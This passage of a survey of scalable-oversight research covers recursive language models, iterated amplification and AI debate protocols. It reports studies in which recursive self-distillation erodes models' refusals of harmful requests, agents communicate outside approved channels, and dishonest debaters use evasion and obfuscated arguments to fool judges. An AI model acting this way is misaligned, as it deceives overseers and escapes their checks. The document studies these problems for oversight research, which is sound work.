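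One response is to have a model do the splitting. Ought's first attempt, in 2019, used GPT-2 to break questions into web searches and got about 30% of the questions right. One such question was which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) think splitting by people is too hard to scale and propose training a much stronger model to do it. A model of roughly human ability, kept up to date with human values, would solve and judge the parts. The stronger model would combine them and earn reward for a correct result and for parts that the human-level model judged to be good.

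This removes the work that Ought's participants found difficult, but nobody then directly judges whether the assembled whole is acceptable. Mai and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a restaurant for a group. Asking each person's preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and booking a table are all harmless steps, but an assistant that does them in the wrong order books a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned. They call the hypothesis that good parts will make a good whole "part-to-complete generalization". They suggest limiting how the model may combine parts, or having the weaker model judge a summary of the complete plan, but they have tested neither the hypothesis nor these remedies.

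## Language models that call themselves

Since Ought's early attempt with GPT-2, models have become good enough at splitting work that engineers let them do it in commercial coding tools. The engineers do this to get better answers to long or complicated requests, not safer ones, and they arrived at HCH's structure without starting from the proposal.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the clearest case of a language model calling itself, using a method meant to work on any prompt. The paper mentions OpenAI's book-summarizing work only as an example of a method that suits a single task.

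### A model that doesn't read its own prompt

OpenAI's GPT-5 could take in at most 272,000 tokens at once, and its answers got worse well before that. A recursive language model (RLM) keeps the text outside the model:

1. The software stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session.
2. It tells the model how long the prompt is, shows it the first few words, and explains how to get at the rest.
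3. The model writes code. The code can search the text, cut it up, and send any piece to another copy of the model along with a question.
4. The software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code printed. The full results stay in the session as variables.
5. The model writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it stores an answer in a variable called Final.

Given the dam report, a model might write a loop that sends each of the 1,000 pages to a copy of itself and asks for every statement about when something was built or replaced. More code could then group the replies by component, and one last copy could read everything about the gates. Like one of Ought's pointers, the variable lets the model pass on text it hasn't read.

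The loop is the main advance over earlier systems, in which a model had to write out every request to a copy of itself in words. A few lines of code can issue 499,500 requests, one for each pair of pages, which is more than any model could write out. To find the gates, the model must still choose the right question to ask about each page.

At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call copies of itself. At depth 1, it can call copies, which only read and answer. At depth 2, the copies have Python sessions and can call copies of their own. When GPT-5 was the top-level model, Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls, so the nodes were not all copies of one model. A later paper, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), uses a single model for both roles.

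### Scores by depth

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of question. CodeQA asks about large collections of program code. BrowseComp-Plus hides the evidence for each answer among 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to sort nearly every line of a long list into categories and then count them. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. These are the scores with GPT-5, out of 100:

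| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came at depth 0, where the model keeps the text in a variable and searches it with code but does not call itself. On CodeQA, depth 3 did no better than depth 0.

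Calling copies helped when the task required understanding nearly every line. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, had its copies label the OOLONG entries line by line, but without copies it used keyword searches instead. OOLONG-Pairs was the only test where every extra level clearly helped. That test has only 20 questions. Its texts are short enough for GPT-5 to read whole, so the difficulty came from the number of comparisons, not the length. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 for the model alone to $0.39 at depth 3.

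In theory, a few levels of recursion add little. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a recursive model can solve with a fixed number of levels, a single model could also solve by condensing its notes whenever its context window filled up. With unlimited depth, a recursive model reaches EXP, the class that weak HCH also reaches with a very deep tree. But current models fall well short of these theoretical limits. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that kept summarizing what it had read scored 70.5, against 91.3 for an RLM at depth 1, although a much smaller model wrote the agent's summaries.

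### When more copies make things worse

With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the OOLONG score rose from 43.5 at depth 0 to 48.0 at depth 1, then fell to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for the drop. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that didn't run, and from depth 2 on, its copies wrote code too and made the same kind of errors. The model also delegated too readily, making thousands of calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

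Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models, using 20 questions per condition. Depth 2 never beat depth 1. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG alone, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0.0 alone to 42.1 at depth 1, but this gain is poor evidence for recursion. In debugging notes, Wang describes a run where the model alone found the answers but scored zero because it wrote explanations instead of using the required format. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and instead gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.

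*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall in accuracy, on tasks where models apply written rules to particular cases. GPT-5.1 worked out airline baggage fees correctly 86.3% of the time with all the rules in its prompt, but 12.5% of the time as an RLM. On tax calculations it fell from 54.3% to 11.4%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about tax barely changed.

An ordinary agent that searched the rules with tools got 88.9% of the baggage fees right, so searching with tools was not the problem. The settings may have contributed, since Dou and colleagues had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and limited the RLM to 10 rounds and 50 calls. The rules may also be hard to divide among copies, because many clauses depend on definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the text. A copy that reads one clause can apply it faithfully and still return the wrong fee, much as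 each page of the dam report is consistent on its own.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments bears directly on whether finding the split is the hard part. They gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of interdependent steps, with and without hints about how to divide them:

| Percentage solved | All subjects | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
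| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the RLM did much worse than the plain model until somebody told it how to split the problem, and then it did better. This supports Wentworth's view, at least for those subjects. The chess result is weaker evidence about splitting, because the ability to run code may by itself help a great deal in chess.

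Training can improve how a model splits a question. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder, and its scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only for the top-level call, assuming that any decent model can answer a sub-question. The trained model is therefore more like H′ in the 2018 loop, which learned to ask sub-questions and combine the answers, than like the product of distillation.

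### Does good behavior survive repeated distillation?

An RLM has to run the whole tree every time it answers. Iterated amplification avoids this through distillation, but its safety argument then depends on the first model's good behavior lasting through every round. Three studies from 2026 test a simpler process in which a model learns from its own output without splitting questions.

Two of them use self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees some extra text, such as a hint, and the student learns to match the teacher's responses without seeing that text. The extra text corresponds to Hugh's assistants, because it is the only difference between teacher and student.

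In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) began with 20 harmful requests that their models refused. The extra text was the word "Excellent". After each small update, the updated model became the next teacher. On 440 other unsafe requests, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97%. The phrase "I like Owls" had a similar effect, but the control phrase, "Do not help with my request", did not.

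They tentatively suggest that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, and that each round adds to the change. Safety training acts mostly on those first words, so a small shift can turn a refusal into an answer. Larger models, which respond more strongly to extra text, changed more.

The headline figures come from the point in training when misbehavior was worst, and randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect. But more ordinary cues also raised compliance. When a simulated user praised the model's refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Harmless requests that the researchers found through a special search raised it to 83%, although a second test, which scores how harmful the answers are, gave only 24%.

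Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They gave models traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the previous one's output. When the models learned by imitation, the traits usually persisted or faded. With enough examples, one trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. When the output consisted of free-standing documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

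The starting point of each round helps reconcile the two results. In Roe and colleagues' imitation experiments, every generation started from the original model, so only text passed from one to the next. They also tried preference training, which taught each model to favor the latest generation's answers over the original model's. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the latest model, but the growth almost always disappeared when each round restarted from the original.

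*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured ability instead of character. Its agents did household tasks in a text simulation, and the teacher's extra text was a summary of past experience. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 57.0% of the time before training, and 66.7%, 61.7% and 41.4% after one, two and three rounds of a standard method. Jin and colleagues traced part of the decline to the teacher. Each student became the next round's teacher, but learning to act without the summary had made it worse at using one. They added a penalty for losing that skill and concentrated training on the steps where the summary mattered most. Success after the three rounds was then 70.8%, 73.4% and 78.4%.

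| Experiment | Each round starts from | Result over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Latest model | Refusals give way to compliance |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Original model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Latest model | Traits grow |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Original model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Jin and colleagues, standard method | Latest model | Ability rises, then collapses |
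| Jin and colleagues, with the penalty | Latest model | Ability keeps rising |

Continuing from the latest model is therefore the most likely cause of runaway change, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Their results conflict on whether incoherence would reveal such a change. Roe and colleagues found that growing traits tended to make a model incoherent, and sometimes it answered only in emojis, so somebody would notice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded models that often produced nonsense, and the ones they kept still did well at mathematics while complying with harmful requests.

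Roe and colleagues find it reassuring that traits fade, because most of theirs were undesirable. Fading is a problem for iterated amplification because honesty might fade too. The published proposal doesn't specify where each round should start. In Cotra's outline, each round trains a new model, while the 2018 loop kept updating the same one. These studies support either starting fresh each round or using a penalty like Jin and colleagues', and testing the model's conduct as well as its accuracy after every round. None of the studies included a person. In iterated amplification, Hugh takes part in every round and might catch the drift, but only on the questions he sees.

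### The shape of HCH without its safety argument

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a recursive model as one in which a copy solves its sub-problem in a separate context and returns only the answer. This is the structure of weak HCH. Some newer systems give the copies more freedom. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) made each copy a full agent that can use files, run code and plan, and had a parent agent write a script to start many of them at once. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4% on a set of OOLONG questions, compared with 71.8% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the same model.

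HCH assumes that its members exchange only questions and answers or, in the strong version, only messages that the design allows. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that large groups of agents had communicated outside approved channels.

Unlike the nodes in Christiano's definition, the nodes of these trees don't imitate any particular person. Language models learn from human writing, so they arguably imitate people loosely, but developers then train them further on rewards, which gives them habits that no writer had. Yudkowsky's objection to inexact copies therefore applies.

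We also don't know whether a given node is trustworthy. But a tree can be more reliable than its individual nodes if some part of it can tell good work from bad. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, try to fix real software bugs. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of them. With eight attempts per bug, at least one was right for 79.0% of the bugs, and a process of criticism and comparison picked a right one for 76.4%.

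They also prove that extra attempts don't by themselves make the right one easier to recognize. Suppose a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability ½ + *σ*. The majority of *r* independent votes is then wrong with probability at most exp(−2*rσ*²). In one of their tests *σ* was 0.04, so about 1,440 votes would be enough to bring the error below 1%. Showing the judge more of the surrounding program raised *σ* to 0.09, which cuts the number to about 285. This is a problem for factored cognition, which keeps each worker's view narrow. The votes also aren't independent, as with copies of Hugh, and if *σ* is negative, more votes make the result worse.

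Finally, no argument shows that the answers from these trees would reflect anyone's values. Zhang and colleagues scored theirs against answer keys, which is reasonable for counting entries in a list. If a city asked an RLM how much disruption to accept in exchange for a cheaper transit line, the answer would combine many judgments by the same model, all shaped by its developer's training. Splitting the question among more copies would not bring the answer closer to what the city's residents would decide after thinking it over.

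## Debates between people at OpenAI and the arguments nobody could refute

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving and Christiano began testing Debate on questions in ordinary language, which the 2018 paper had left to later work. People played the debaters, just as Ought had people play the copies of Hugh. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. They wanted rules that would let people who know no physics get correct answers from people who do.

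In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer to a question and another defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who didn't know the subject. The team also tried questions about texts the judge couldn't read, but settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought and little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

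At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, much as in the 2018 game. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk and measure how much debate improved their accuracy. Those workers tended to rush, but even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem didn't reliably find the correct answer. The team then reasoned that if honesty has a real advantage, it should be obvious, so they stopped looking for small improvements and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

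### Tactics that won

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid answering directly. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters kept repeating the most appealing parts of their arguments. Irving and colleagues had expected debates to narrow to a single point, but these did not.

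By the end of 2020 the team had added a rule for each way in which a dishonest debater might win or force a draw:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evade questions | Debaters make short claims and objections. The next round is about one of these, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Be first to frame the problem, in a misleading way | Both sides argue and object at the same time |
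| Make claims that are true but misleading together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a phrase in two senses | Debaters can question an earlier copy of the opponent |
| Return to the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Overstate confidence | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

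Deducting points from a debater for choosing the topic works because the debaters know more than the judge. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to pursue it, then win them back by exposing it. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument has no mistake to find, so they never recover the points they gave up.

The last rule corrects a flaw in rewarding only wins. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the honest debater says so, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the honest debater scores higher on average, at −0.10 against −0.18.

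The 2018 paper had mentioned simultaneous statements and stated confidence as options, but the team developed most of these rules in response to debates that had gone wrong. The team also had to learn how to choose judges, and its later test accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Judges had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The team worried that this assumption could hinder training, because a debater might gain nothing by becoming somewhat less dishonest.

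### Questioning an earlier copy

One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that water spills over, because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the opponent could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining this took more text than the rules allowed, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

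Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that she first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need, but no one could foresee them all. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

This became cross-examination. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent wrote the phrase, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack. If it usually says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills over. If it usually says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's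 time.

Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes for doing so. In the first, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debate resumes from where the phrase at issue first appeared. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In the second, each debater has a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate's answer is recognizably different from the debater's, the other side wins. A reader noticed that a blind guess between the two answers is right half the time, so any team that expected to lose the debate would demand the test.

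With a language model, a developer can make the copy just by removing the later messages from the model's context. Training may be harder, because each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium for training to settle on.

### One bad step in a hundred

Barnes ran into a more serious problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would reach farther. She knew this argument was probably wrong, but couldn't find the flaw.

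Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, but neither debater can find the faulty step.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is right. Bob knows from a separate argument that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. If exactly one is wrong and he has no idea which, he rates each step 99% likely to be right. The judge has time to examine one step. Alice says it is right, Bob says it is very probably right, and 99 times out of 100 the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

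Now suppose the argument is sound and Alice attacks it, saying there is a mistake somewhere but rating each step 99% likely to be right. The judge sees almost the same debate as when the argument is false. Letting such vague doubts defeat the false argument would mean rejecting the sound one too, but requiring the critic to name the faulty step protects the false one. A judge who checks steps at random would have to check 90 out of 100 to have a 90% chance of finding the bad one, or 900,000 in an argument with a million steps.

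Bob can offer his separate argument, but Alice can reply that it also contains a mistake she can't locate. In one example, a number of several hundred digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no small factors and that it has no large ones. Bob knows one of these is false but can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat Debate in practice, because Bob could probably convince a judge that a mistake in the short proof behind his test would be much easier to find than the factors.

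They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can defend "*A* is true" in the same way, by picking another such statement *B* and claiming that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. Again, if *A* is false, exactly one of the new claims is false. Each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After seven rounds there are 128, each more than 99% likely to be true. Alice doesn't have to know which one is false, and not knowing helps her.

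Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were using, and the honest arguments looked no simpler than these. They began writing out two honest arguments in full, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the two sides' estimates was about 100% versus 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a small point of physics to side with the honest debater.

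This evidence is only suggestive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, but Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could obfuscate reliably. The team had written a number of such arguments and looked them over, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes.

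One reader suggested letting Bob argue that Alice's argument looks suspicious. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might be impossible to explain. For example, an experienced physicist may sense that one approach makes a problem messier than another, but be unable to show why using only premises a layperson accepts.

Iterated amplification has the same problem, even though nobody in it is trying to deceive. Suppose Hugh splits a question into 100 parts and the model gets 99 right. If the conclusion depends on every part, Hugh reaches a wrong answer, which becomes training data. In a reply to a reader, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. One can't always tell such a split from a good one without checking the whole tree. OpenAI's 2018 puzzles avoided this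 problem because every chain of questions ended in facts that the expert could look up, and the model could learn all the steps in between.

### Writing out every step

The 2018 proof assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. In its simplest protocol, Alice carries out a set of instructions and writes down every step. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If there are *T* steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, but the number of human judgments doesn't depend on *T*. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

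In the 100-step case, Bob would read all 100 steps and find the bad one, because the protocol assumes that each step is either mechanical or a judgment whose outcome he can predict. He therefore doesn't face the original difficulty of being unable to tell which step is wrong even after reading them all.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which Alice predicts how people would vote. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan says to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice drops one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. Bob can accept this estimate or stop the debate to challenge it. If he challenges it, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob never challenges her, Alice's final answer stands. Whenever people might disagree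 on a verdict, the debaters jointly draw a random number to decide which one the plan continues with, so that neither debater can choose it.

The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The result requires that small changes in people's judgments have only a limited effect on the answer. If the probability of each verdict shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kε*. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the plan.

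The number of judgments doesn't grow, but it can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples when Bob objects, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million judgments for a single objection. A version of the theorem that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants, and a practical system might work with far fewer judgments, but the proof doesn't show how few would be enough.

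The larger limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument may be far too long to produce, even when a short version would be enough for another AI system. The debaters would then have to return to splitting large claims and exploring only some of the pieces, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

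### Letting Bob admit that he doesn't know

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to give reasonable probabilities. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the game goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
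2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
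5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the game repeats from step 2. At the last level, a person's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in steps 2 to 5. The possible gain is larger in later rounds, so if Bob lies early and has to correct himself later, he loses more than he gained.

Take Alice's false 100-step argument again, and suppose the judge checks a single step. Bob says that the conclusion is false and each step is 99% likely to be right. These numbers are consistent, because he also says that exactly one step is wrong. Alice has to show that one of his numbers is off. She picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is right, she gains 0.01, and if it is wrong, she loses 0.99. On average she gains

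0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If she says "too high", the average is also zero. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she could gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the mistake is.

But Bob could say the same about a true argument. If all 100 steps are right and he still rates each at 99%, Alice gains only 0.01 by picking one and saying "too low". So he can deny a true conclusion while being almost right about every step. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that meet a stability condition. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most *ρε*.

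For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100. If the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, a critic would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favor, to change the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. The same applies to computer programs, where Alice would need to provide enough tests that her case is convincing even if Bob doubts some of them.

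The main theorem has two parts. If an honest Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and can find a stable split, she earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so when the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim rather than risk accepting a false one.

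The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split. This would be infeasible for 100 sub-claims, so Alice has to split the argument into a few large pieces, then split those.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the wrong side may win some debates. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob responds, so the developer has to train Bob more often than Alice.

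The theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of one sub-claim given the others. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

### Choosing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen released in October 2026, handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim and says which sub-claims are true. Bob checks whether the split is too sensitive to mistakes. If it is, Alice loses. If not, he picks a sub-claim at random and the game continues with it until a person judges the last claim.

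Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a modeling assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her, without knowing anything about the papers beforehand. Nine such checks would catch her more than 90% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support it, the rules reject her argument as too sensitive, because a single mistake would reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50.

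For other ways of combining sub-claims, Bob finds the best sampling probabilities by solving a linear program. The sensitivity measure he uses, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to *ρ*. If Alice's first answer is false, Bob catches her in each debate with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. An honest Alice still has to find a suitable way to split her claim into sub-claims and know the answers to them.

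Exposing a lie can still take many debates. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, one debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, so about 2,360 debates are needed for a 90% chance. Checking the whole tree would take far more work, since with 99 sub-claims at each split it has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

No protocol can do much better without more information about how human judgment works. Li and colleagues prove that a protocol that can only request judgments needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* of them, including Bob's own, to be right with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. To be right 90% of the time about the 100-step argument, Bob and the judge must examine at least 80 steps between them. So the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano described is not just a result of badly chosen rules. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores having a single system prove its answers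 to the judge without an opponent.

### A judge who makes the same mistake every time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a measure called debate query complexity to show how little a judge has to read. It doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because most of what the judge reads is the location of the mistake, and Bob doesn't know that location.

All of these protocols also depend on the judge's final verdict. The 2023 protocol allows for people who disagree at random, but leaves open what happens when judges are wrong about a particular set of questions. Asking more people doesn't help if they all share the same misconception, and a debater who knows about it can steer the debate toward it. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed the same year that such systematic errors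 could let dishonest debaters win. They argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A jury would help only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### What it would take to run one

OpenAI had people debate under its rules. The papers on the three later protocols prove theorems and don't report any debates between language models. Carro and colleagues also class doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate as theoretical work, separate from the studies in which researchers trained models to debate. The closest large-scale use that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions is a method of training models in mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

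Doubly-efficient debate would be the easiest to try. A team could prompt one model to carry out a plan and show its evidence at every step, prompt a second to object to a step, and send that step to human raters. The team would have to decide how small a step should be and how many raters to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without raters once the system is in use, and trusting the first model's answer unless the second objects. This works only if training has made the second model a good enough critic.

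Prover-estimator debate requires more decisions. The mathematics assumes a fixed rule for working out the main answer from the sub-answers, but in an ordinary debate someone has to decide whether five pieces of evidence establish a claim. The team also has to choose *ρ* and the number of rounds before training, because these set the rewards. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds of splitting, the reward for the first answer is at most 1/4,096, while the last judgment can move the score by up to 1. A learning algorithm might have trouble detecting such a small reward among much larger random changes.

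*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests getting Bob's probabilities by sampling a model's answer many times, or by reading the probability the model gives to the word "true". It also proposes a simpler first experiment, in which both models read an argument step by step and the researchers compare the probabilities they assign to each step being true. A team that trained the full protocol could use Alice's average reward to tell whether training had worked, without an answer key, provided the theorem's assumptions held.

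The October 2026 protocol needs no probabilities from Bob, but it needs the fixed rule and a split that isn't too sensitive. This suits claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. For mathematical claims, where every step matters, the prover-estimator paper suggests requiring a proof that a program such as Lean can check. For long chains of ordinary reasoning in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion and no proof checker applies, a builder still needs debaters who can write out every step and recognize the faulty one.

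## Do debates help a judge when nobody is trained to debate?

Several other teams have tested something close to the simple game of 2018 by having people or existing models argue and measuring how often the judge reached the right answer. These experiments cost little because they need no training run.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

In two 2022 studies, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people short arguments for rival answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. According to Carro and colleagues, the arguments did not make people more accurate, whether they saw one turn or two.

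In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team and hid the story from the judge altogether. Two debaters who had read the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long, argued for different answers and could support their claims with verified quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

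Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in 2024. People who hadn't seen the story got 88% of the questions right after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges got 76% right with a debate and 48% without help. In a talk that year, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that judges in this study became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants got better at it. He also said the model judge was too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

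*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues report that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

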